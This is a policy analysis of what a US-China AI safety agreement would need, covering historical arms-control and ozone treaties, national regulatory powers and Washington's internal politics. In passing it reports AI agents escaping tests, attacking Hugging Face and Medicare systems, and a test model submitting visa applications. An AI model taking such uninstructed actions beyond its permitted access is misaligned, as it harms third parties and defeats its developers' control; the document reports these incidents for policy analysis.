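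We can infer little about treaties from this evidence, because a leader can change economic policy alone but needs a foreign partner to reach an agreement. Jones and Olken also checked whether armed conflict changed after a leader died and found no unusual change, though they warn that wars are so rare that their sample could miss an effect. The results for democracies don't rule out an effect on diplomacy either, because a president often has more freedom over foreign policy than over the economy.

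### Whether hawks make peace more easily

Richard Nixon had a long record as an anti-communist when he visited China in 1972. The saying that only Nixon could go to China means that voters trust a leader known for toughness to make peace more than they trust one known for preferring diplomacy.

The reasoning is that a hawk's support is better evidence that a deal is sound than a dove's. Suppose half of all possible deals are sound. A dove would back every sound deal and 80% of the unsound ones, while a hawk would back half of the sound deals and 5% of the unsound ones. If a dove backs a deal, voters should put the chance that it is sound at 1/1.8, or 56%. If a hawk backs it, the chance is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. The drawback in this example is that the hawk turns down half of the sound deals and never asks voters to approve them.

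Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* to test whether voters respond this way. In one from 2017, 1,200 Americans read about a fictional president in 2027 during a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Some read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. He then either withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises or changed nothing.

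Withdrawing raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points, but of a hawkish one by only 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, the dove more severely. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval while the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and they saw the hawk as more moderate for making it.

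The experiment measured reactions to an imaginary president, and a troop withdrawal is easier to picture than a cap on training runs. The historical evidence is also mixed. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) note in *The Ratification Premium* that some studies find leaders acting against type while others find them following their ideology. They argue that a dovish president can overcome voters' doubts by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. Barack Obama, for example, won the votes of 13 Republican senators for New START in 2010 after promising more than $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

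A hawk's long record of opposition reassures voters at home, but it may make the foreign government suspect that the hawk's offer is a trick. On AI, the closest equivalent is a leader known for wanting to win the race, as Trump is. Such a leader could probably persuade American voters to accept a limit more easily than a critic of the industry could, but might need stronger verification to convince Beijing that the limit wasn't a way to stay ahead.

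### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and wanted international control of nuclear energy. Advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, provided what Young calls intellectual leadership by proposing an international authority that would own uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. They had concluded that inspectors could not reliably tell peaceful work from military work in plants run by individual countries.

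President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, partly because senators respected him. Baruch added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would also keep its bombs until the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first, and would not give up the veto. Baruch insisted on his terms and pressed for a vote by the end of the year. On 30 December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted in favour and none against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet participation, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

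American power was enormous but gave Baruch little leverage, because the Soviet Union could refuse the plan and build a bomb anyway. He was also a poor broker, and a more flexible negotiator might have dropped the rule that no country could veto its own punishment. The rule mattered little in practice, since no vote could have forced a great power to accept punishment.

The rival explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that American and Soviet interests left no room for a deal. Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the plan would have opened the Soviet Union to foreign inspectors while the United States still had its weapons. Truman would not give up those weapons first. This explains the failure better than Baruch's manner does, because a softer rule on punishment would not have settled which country had to take the first risk. China would have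 a similar complaint about an AI agreement that required immediate inspections of its data centres but put off dealing with the American lead in chips.

### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the American and Soviet governments tried twice to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The two leaders met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, where they agreed in principle to remove the missiles and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev would accept the package only if the United States kept its work on missile defence in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement.

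In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package. Foreign ministers and negotiators settled the details over the following months, and in December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed each to inspect the other's sites. Together they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

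The second attempt succeeded after the terms changed. The personalities and offices were the same in both years, so they can't explain the different outcome. Young's concept of entrepreneurial leadership helps explain it, because someone had to see that a smaller deal was available and separate it from the larger one. Soviet scientists also contributed. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had recently returned from internal exile, argued publicly that American missile defences would be easy to overcome and should not block a deal.

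Reagan also had missiles to trade. In 1981 he had proposed to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Many people thought he had designed the proposal for Moscow to reject. The deployment began in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. By 1987 the American missiles were in place, and Gorbachev could get them removed only by giving up his own.

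Another explanation is economic. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and the price of oil, one of its main exports, had collapsed in 1986. Any Soviet leader would have wanted to spend less on security, and these missiles were a small part of each side's arsenal. The Soviet government had also agreed in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power, to resume arms talks.

The deaths of three Soviet leaders between 1982 and 1985 provide a rough version of Jones and Olken's test. Leonid Brezhnev's successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, inherited the same economic problems and died before accepting anything like the INF Treaty. Gorbachev accepted it within three years of taking office. One sequence of deaths can't separate his influence from that of the oil price, but he could have responded to economic pressure by cutting other spending instead. That pressure may have made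 some kind of deal likely, while Gorbachev did more to determine its date and its unusually intrusive inspections.

The case also fits the argument about hawks. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, and in 1988 the Senate approved his treaty by 93 votes to 5. Gorbachev's reputation as a reformer made it easier for foreigners to trust him.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the loss, but the discovery made it harder to justify delaying limits on them.

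Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wanted to cut CFC production by up to 95%, while the European Community at first preferred a cap that its producers could easily meet. Benedick had structural power because Congress was considering restricting imports from countries that did nothing about CFCs. At home, some members of Reagan's cabinet opposed strict limits, but Reagan decided in favour of a strong treaty in June 1987.

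Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, did not have the power of a national government. He called the heads of the main delegations into small private meetings, proposed his own text and pressed them to compromise. They agreed to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Tolba is the clearest example of an entrepreneurial leader in these three cases, but the parties were already moving toward each other. Young notes that the scientific evidence was gaining influence in Germany, which weakened its common position with Britain and France. This made American success easier. DuPont, the largest producer, also came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It expected new rules in the United States and preferred ones that also bound its European competitors, and it had a good chance of selling the substitutes.

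Economic incentives could explain much of the outcome without the efforts of Tolba or Benedick. American officials estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs far exceeded the costs, even if few other countries joined. In terms of the earlier games, cutting CFCs was close to the best choice for the United States whatever others did.

That estimate, however, depended on the science, and DuPont changed its position partly because the science made regulation likely. Young argues that, in general, interested parties try to control ideas, but ideas can also influence events independently. The brokers probably affected the size and timing of the cuts more than whether governments would eventually make any. Earlier cuts mattered a lot here because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades.

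Industry is the least encouraging part of the comparison with AI. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, but a company that stopped training more capable models would have no obvious substitute to sell. AI companies, like DuPont, do want rules that bind their competitors, which is one reason Amodei supports joint limits.

### What an AI agreement would need someone to do

The three cases suggest six functions that somebody has to perform. They don't all require a president, and most don't require the same person.

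| Function | What it would involve for AI | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Decide whether the purpose is to share warnings, ban certain uses or limit training | Reagan's 1981 offer to give up a whole type of missile |
| Hold the negotiation | Keep the parties talking and draft terms they can all accept | Tolba's private meetings |
| Judge the technical evidence | Advise on how dangerous a model is and whether inspections would work | Soviet scientists' advice on missile defence |
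| Bind agencies and companies | Make the armed forces, ministries and developers follow the terms | Reagan's decision to overrule cabinet opposition on CFCs |
| Secure ratification | Win the legal approval that the agreement needs at home | The Senate's 93 to 5 vote for the INF Treaty |
| Carry it past a change of government | Persuade or oblige successors to keep the promise | Four later presidents who kept the INF Treaty before Trump withdrew from it in 2019 |

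Political leaders can help by setting an agreement's aim early, while negotiators still can't predict how the rules will affect their interests over time. Young calls this a "veil of uncertainty", and it gives negotiators less reason to fight over who benefits. The idea applies to a shared system for testing AI models, since nobody knows which country would gain most from one, but not to a cap on chips, because Washington and Beijing both know who has more of them.

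A person who suits one function may be a bad choice for another. Truman chose Baruch to help win ratification, but Baruch was a poor broker. An AI negotiator whom senators trust might likewise have little room to compromise with China, so there is a case for leaving some of the drafting to someone like Tolba, whose position doesn't depend on either government.

Technical judgement would be particularly difficult to organise. In the ozone talks, delegations could argue from the same findings because scientists from many countries had published a joint assessment. Many of the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that built it, which has an interest in what they conclude. A foreign government would also hesitate to accept the company's word that a model was safe. The experts would need access to the model, independence from the developer and the trust of both sides,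 and few people now have all three.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so as few as 34 of the 100 senators can block one. *The politics of arms control treaty ratification* describes how years of diplomacy can be lost at this stage, citing the Treaty of Versailles and SALT II, a 1979 agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. Both governments still largely observed its limits until 1986, so an unratified agreement can restrain two rivals as long as each finds it useful.

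A U.S. president can avoid a Senate vote by choosing a less formal kind of agreement, but a successor can then leave it more easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way. Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. Presidents can also leave ratified treaties, as Trump did with the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it.

Nabers (2009) argues that leadership lasts when elites in other countries adopt the leader's vision of international order as their own. If so, a president who used chip exports to force an agreement on China might find that it lasted only until China could make enough chips itself. The agreement would be more likely to last if Chinese officials came to believe, for their own reasons, that the restricted systems were dangerous. An incident channel depends less on shared beliefs than a limit on training does. Two leaders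 could open one without a Senate vote, and officials who used it to contain an accident would have a reason to keep it open under the next government.

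## What a government must be able to do at home

Two leaders could open an incident channel quickly, but it would carry few warnings if companies didn't report incidents to either government. More ambitious agreements also depend on companies. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government that promises other countries it will keep dangerous models off the market must be able to make its own companies comply.

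Some promises don't depend on companies. Trump and Xi, for example, can carry out their understanding on military decisions by giving orders to their own armed forces. A government can also sign first and legislate later, as long as the law is in place when the promise takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. If the United States ratified a limit on training and Congress never passed a law to implement it, the country would be in breach as soon as a company exceeded the limit.

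### Four capacities

To keep a promise about companies, a government needs four capacities:

- **Learning:** it finds out in time what the most capable models can do, and when one has caused harm or nearly done so.
- **Testing:** experts who answer to the government can examine a model and reach their own verdict.
- **Stopping:** it has the legal power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model, including one that a company uses only internally.
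- **Penalising:** it can make breaking the rules cost a company more than the company gains.

For an incident channel, a government mainly needs to be able to learn about incidents. For a shared test before release, it also needs to be able to test models, and to stop a release if failing the test is to have any consequence. A cap on training runs depends less on testing than on the other three abilities, because it limits computation.

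### Washington's voluntary system

The United States matters most because most of the leading AI companies are American. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (which later reports list under its parent, SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

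The accord is not legally binding, though it acknowledges that governments might eventually make the measures law. CNA reports that the companies and the White House added dates on 3 December. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls. The wording on board review is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January.

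Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines make it easier to notice when a company falls behind. But each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor, so it could meet every deadline with weak standards and a lenient auditor.

The US government is also trying to learn about AI incidents sooner. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. That incident led to the first action by the administration's new AI task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of the leaders is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and ways round a model's safeguards.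 The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its first official meeting on 15 October, to settle how the government should handle AI. That meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

A day later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. The attack on Hugging Face appears to fit this definition. It would not fit if a hacker had used hidden instructions to trick the same agents into the attack, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed. That distinction helps engineers find the cause, but a foreign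 hospital under attack would need a warning in either case, so an incident channel would probably need a broader definition.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to share incidents and near-misses voluntarily, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies can send them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian testing body, among other places. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

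The US AI safety center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also the center's acting director. The center has stopped publishing its findings on particular models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the results, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money.

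In June, Executive Order 14409 directed national security agencies to develop a separate, classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. Developers that take part would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to a first group of trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

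CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in September the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Keeping parts of a hacking test secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from it and companies could train their models to pass it. But Beijing would have no reason to trust a result from a test it couldn't examine, so any shared test would need at least some questions that both governments can see.

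The federal government can stop a model if it is determined enough. Its June directive to Anthropic had the effect of stopping two models. But the directive concerned who could use them, and no general federal law lets an agency hold back a model because it failed a safety test.

### Congress and the states

Congress could change this. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original text would have stopped states from imposing new requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

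In November Trahan proposed a new version of the bill that would let stricter state laws remain in force. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not yet agreed to it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

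Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. So any AI law will need some Republican votes, and many more if Trump opposes it.

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus on what a law should contain. Proposals range from mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" to a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

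For now, the binding American rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

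The law defines such an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Medicare, would normally count only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let the state block a release.

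New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban. Other state laws regulate particular uses of AI. One Illinois law, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

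State AI laws are a weak basis for an American promise abroad. Only the federal government can make treaties, and the Trump administration is trying to weaken these laws. In December 2025, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The federal government could hardly offer China a commitment based on state laws while its own lawyers were asking judges to strike those laws down.

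The technology industry wants one national standard in place of state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most. His association estimates that overriding the state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though that figure depends on the association's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

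Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a proposal to override state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Those are the risks an international agreement would cover, so a federal law limited to them might meet less opposition from the states than a general one.

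### Brussels: strong powers after release

The European Union has powers that the US government lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

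The European Commission's AI Office first used its investigatory powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates this to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The office sent one set of requests to developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

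The European Commission sent safety questions to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, thinks the companies' warnings about AI may partly be marketing. But AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she also says a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the Commission has not announced a fine or recall over these incidents.

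The European Commission's powers are weakest before a model's release, when both of 2026's best-known incidents happened. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, the Commission can act only after containment has failed, and a company might still challenge it in court. The voluntary American accord covers training as well as deployment, so in this respect it is broader than the EU's binding law.

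The EU also has few frontier developers of its own. It can keep a model out of the European market, which is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers, but it can't send inspectors into a Californian data centre without American consent. The EU could therefore promise other governments to keep unsafe models off its own market, but not that nobody would train them.

### Beijing and London

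China controls the launch of AI services to its public more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of generative AI services that could influence public opinion and file those services with the authorities, who can withhold approval. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern a model's output, including political subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and hidden data in the file.

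These rules do little about a model that could escape from a test or help someone build a weapon. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. It is less clear whether they cover publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as many leading Chinese developers do. China also requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, but that duty depends on the damage to networks. A developer could lose control of an agent that does too little damage to trigger the duty.

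The Chinese government has more influence over companies than its AI rules suggest. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The government could probably stop a frontier training run just as quickly if it learned of the run. State-backed laboratories in China do test models for dangerous abilities, but the filing rules don't require companies to pass such tests. China therefore has more power to stop a model than established ways of knowing when to do so, which is roughly the opposite of Britain's position.

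The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has one of the largest public teams for testing frontier models. Companies often give it access to models before release, and it tests them for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and hacking. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had examined.

However, the institute relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily and can't compel them to give it access, and ministers have no specific power to block a release on its advice. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models. Until those rules become law, Britain can give other governments good evidence about a model but can't guarantee what its developer will do.

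The table compares the position on 4 December 2026.

| Government | Learning | Testing | Stopping | Penalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Voluntary reports; a reporting system is in preparation | A small civilian centre and classified tests of hacking ability | No general power over unsafe models; has ordered limits on foreign users | No penalty for breaking the accord |
| California and New York | Legal duty to report certain incidents; New York's starts in January | No major testing body of their own | No power to block a release under their frontier laws | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
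| European Union | Binding requests for information and a duty to report serious incidents | Can evaluate models, with help from outside experts | Can restrict, withdraw or recall models in the EU, with little reach during testing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| China | Filing before public launch; reports of serious cyber incidents | Mainly tests of content | Can refuse a public launch; strong informal influence | Fines and suspension of services |
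| United Kingdom | What companies agree to share | A large expert institute | No specific power | No specific penalty |

The difference in fines could affect whether a company follows the rules. Suppose a company with a turnover of 30 billion could earn an extra 200 million by breaking a safety rule. The maximum European fine would be 900 million, so breaking the rule would be unprofitable if the company saw more than a 22% chance of being fined that amount. A single Californian fine of 1 million wouldn't deter the company even if the fine were certain, although bad publicity might.

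### Whether voluntary promises are enough

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that they are faster than laws. The six companies signed the White House accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A law written in 2021 might also have missed the problem of agents escaping from tests. Vice President JD Vance prefers working with the companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The companies also have a reason to behave well, since another serious accident could lead to the strict laws they'd rather avoid.

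Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made under President Biden. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%, and only 17% for protecting model weights from theft. The scores cover only public disclosures, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest. But a foreign government would be in much the same position as the researchers, unable to give credit for work it couldn't see.

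A country's international promise is harder to keep than one company's, because any single company can break it for the whole country. If each of the six signatories had a 95% chance of complying, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all six complied would be about 74%. At 99% each, it would be about 94%. Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models but are not among the six, so the chance that the whole country complied would be lower still.

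A law can't guarantee compliance either, and a president can choose not to enforce it. But it binds companies that would never have volunteered, and it stays in force when a chief executive changes strategy. Senator Elizabeth Warren says that Nvidia, which signed the accord, shows why technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves.

How much law a government needs depends on what it promises. An incident channel could get its first warnings from voluntary company reports, and a late report would make the channel less useful but not useless. A limit on training needs more legal force, because one company that secretly exceeded it could give its country the advantage the other side feared. Beijing would probably not accept such a limit if it depended on an accord that American companies can leave at any time, and Washington would probably not accept one that depended on Beijing's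 informal influence.

### Depending on companies for information

Even a government with strong laws needs AI companies' help to use them. The US road-safety agency can buy the cars it crash-tests from a dealer, but nobody can buy a frontier model that its developer hasn't released. Inspectors need the company to give them access, and they often need its engineers to explain what they find.

Some governments also rely on companies to write the tests. For its first benchmark with CAISSI, Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. On average, the models answered about half the questions accurately, and the best model answered about 67% accurately. The models usually answered even when they recognised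 that a question might be dangerous.

That information is useful, and it didn't make the industry look good. Scale also keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. But Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. There is no evidence that these ties affected DualChem. A government would still need its own chemists and engineers to be sure, and $10 million a year doesn't pay for many of them.

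Companies that supply a government's knowledge of AI can end up shaping its rules. Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. Officials who can't judge which incidents matter may adopt the definitions companies suggest, which will tend to fit the monitoring the companies already do. Under the White House accord, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. If Congress later turns those standards into law, newcomers will have to follow rules their largest competitors wrote.

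But the industry doesn't always get its way. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked him to veto it. Companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which would make it less dependent on developers.

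The Federation of American Scientists proposes that existing government-funded research centres assess the standards for frontier models. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. Their assessments would take extra time and money, and officials would still make the final decision. The proposal also wouldn't guarantee access, because the scheme under EO 14409 is voluntary. Fiefia's Utah bill would protect employees who disclose problems, so officials could learn of dangers that a company chose not to report.

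## Who decides in Washington and Beijing

Even governments that could control their AI companies would have to settle disagreements at home before they could agree with each other. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments and with their own legislators, ministries and interest groups, and a deal has to satisfy both sides. Putnam called the range of deals that a country would accept at home its win-set. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

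### How a narrow range at home can help or hurt

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's data centres. Beijing prefers few inspections but would accept up to 10. Washington prefers many but needs at least 4. Both would accept any number from 4 to 10, and if the negotiators split the difference, they settle on 7.

Suppose the Senate would reject anything below 8. That leaves 8, 9 and 10, so the midpoint rises to 9. Having less freedom at home has gained the American negotiator two inspections a year. But if the Senate insists on at least 12, no number suits both countries, and the talks fail even though both presidents would have accepted 7.

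Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate how stubborn their legislators are, and the other side has a reason to doubt them. If Beijing thinks the demand for 8 is a bluff and holds out for 7, the two sides may miss a deal that was available. A president can also misjudge the Senate, sign at 7 and lose the vote. Putnam called this involuntary defection, because the president breaks the promise without meaning to.

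Putnam counted as domestic approval any decision, formal or informal, that a country needs to endorse a deal or carry it out. An export office that stalls paperwork or an army that keeps inspectors out can undo an agreement just as a hostile legislature can. An official's rank may therefore be a poor guide to their power over an AI agreement.

### Trump, Bessent and Lutnick

Donald Trump makes the final decisions within the executive branch, but sometimes slowly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pushing for tighter rules on Chinese access to American chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). He got them in November, hours before he and Trump left for Asia. Trump also leaves unpleasant subjects to others. He was not expected to raise the suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips with Xi Jinping, but Bessent planned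 to raise it in his own meetings.

According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China. This means that a finance minister speaks for the United States on AI safety. On 20 September he proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip controls out of the offer (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi approved the idea later that month. Bessent said in a speech that one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

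Scott Bessent's Treasury Department has few powers over AI itself. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department licenses chip exports and keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that need special permission to buy American technology. It also houses CAISI, the government's civilian AI testing centre, so Bessent would need Lutnick's staff to work out a shared test with China.

The two men fell out in public on 13 November, when Bessent complained on CNBC that Commerce had not blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore company. Megaspeed has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and is suspected of passing some to Chinese buyers. Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted it on the list for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for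 not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) adds that Megaspeed said last December there was "no evidence" that it had shipped chips illegally.

Under the formal rules, a committee of several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, which may be how one department delayed a listing that the others supported.

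Trump defended both men. He told reporters that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing, but only to avoid a "blow-up with China", and Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that he ruled out firing Lutnick. On 16 November, Commerce issued the tighter chip rule that Bessent had wanted. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports only that the Treasury and State departments helped draft it. On either account, Lutnick no longer controlled his own department's rule. Four days later, Bessent played down the quarrel, saying that everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

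The quarrel was about how strictly to keep chips from China, and it isn't evidence that Lutnick objects to talks on AI safety. Bessent, who runs those talks, is the stricter of the two on chips, and a reputation for toughness may help him at home.

It also affects his bargaining position. When he tells Beijing that chip controls are not negotiable, Chinese officials can see that powerful colleagues agree with him. But they can also see that Trump and Lutnick are more flexible, and can try to deal with them instead. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Xi's team should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration. She considers Trump himself "Xi's best option".

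### Diplomats, generals and spies

Secretary of State Marco Rubio has a smaller role in the AI talks than his title suggests, but his department would become more important if the talks produced a formal text. By law, other departments must consult the secretary of state before concluding an international agreement, and the secretary must report such agreements to Congress.

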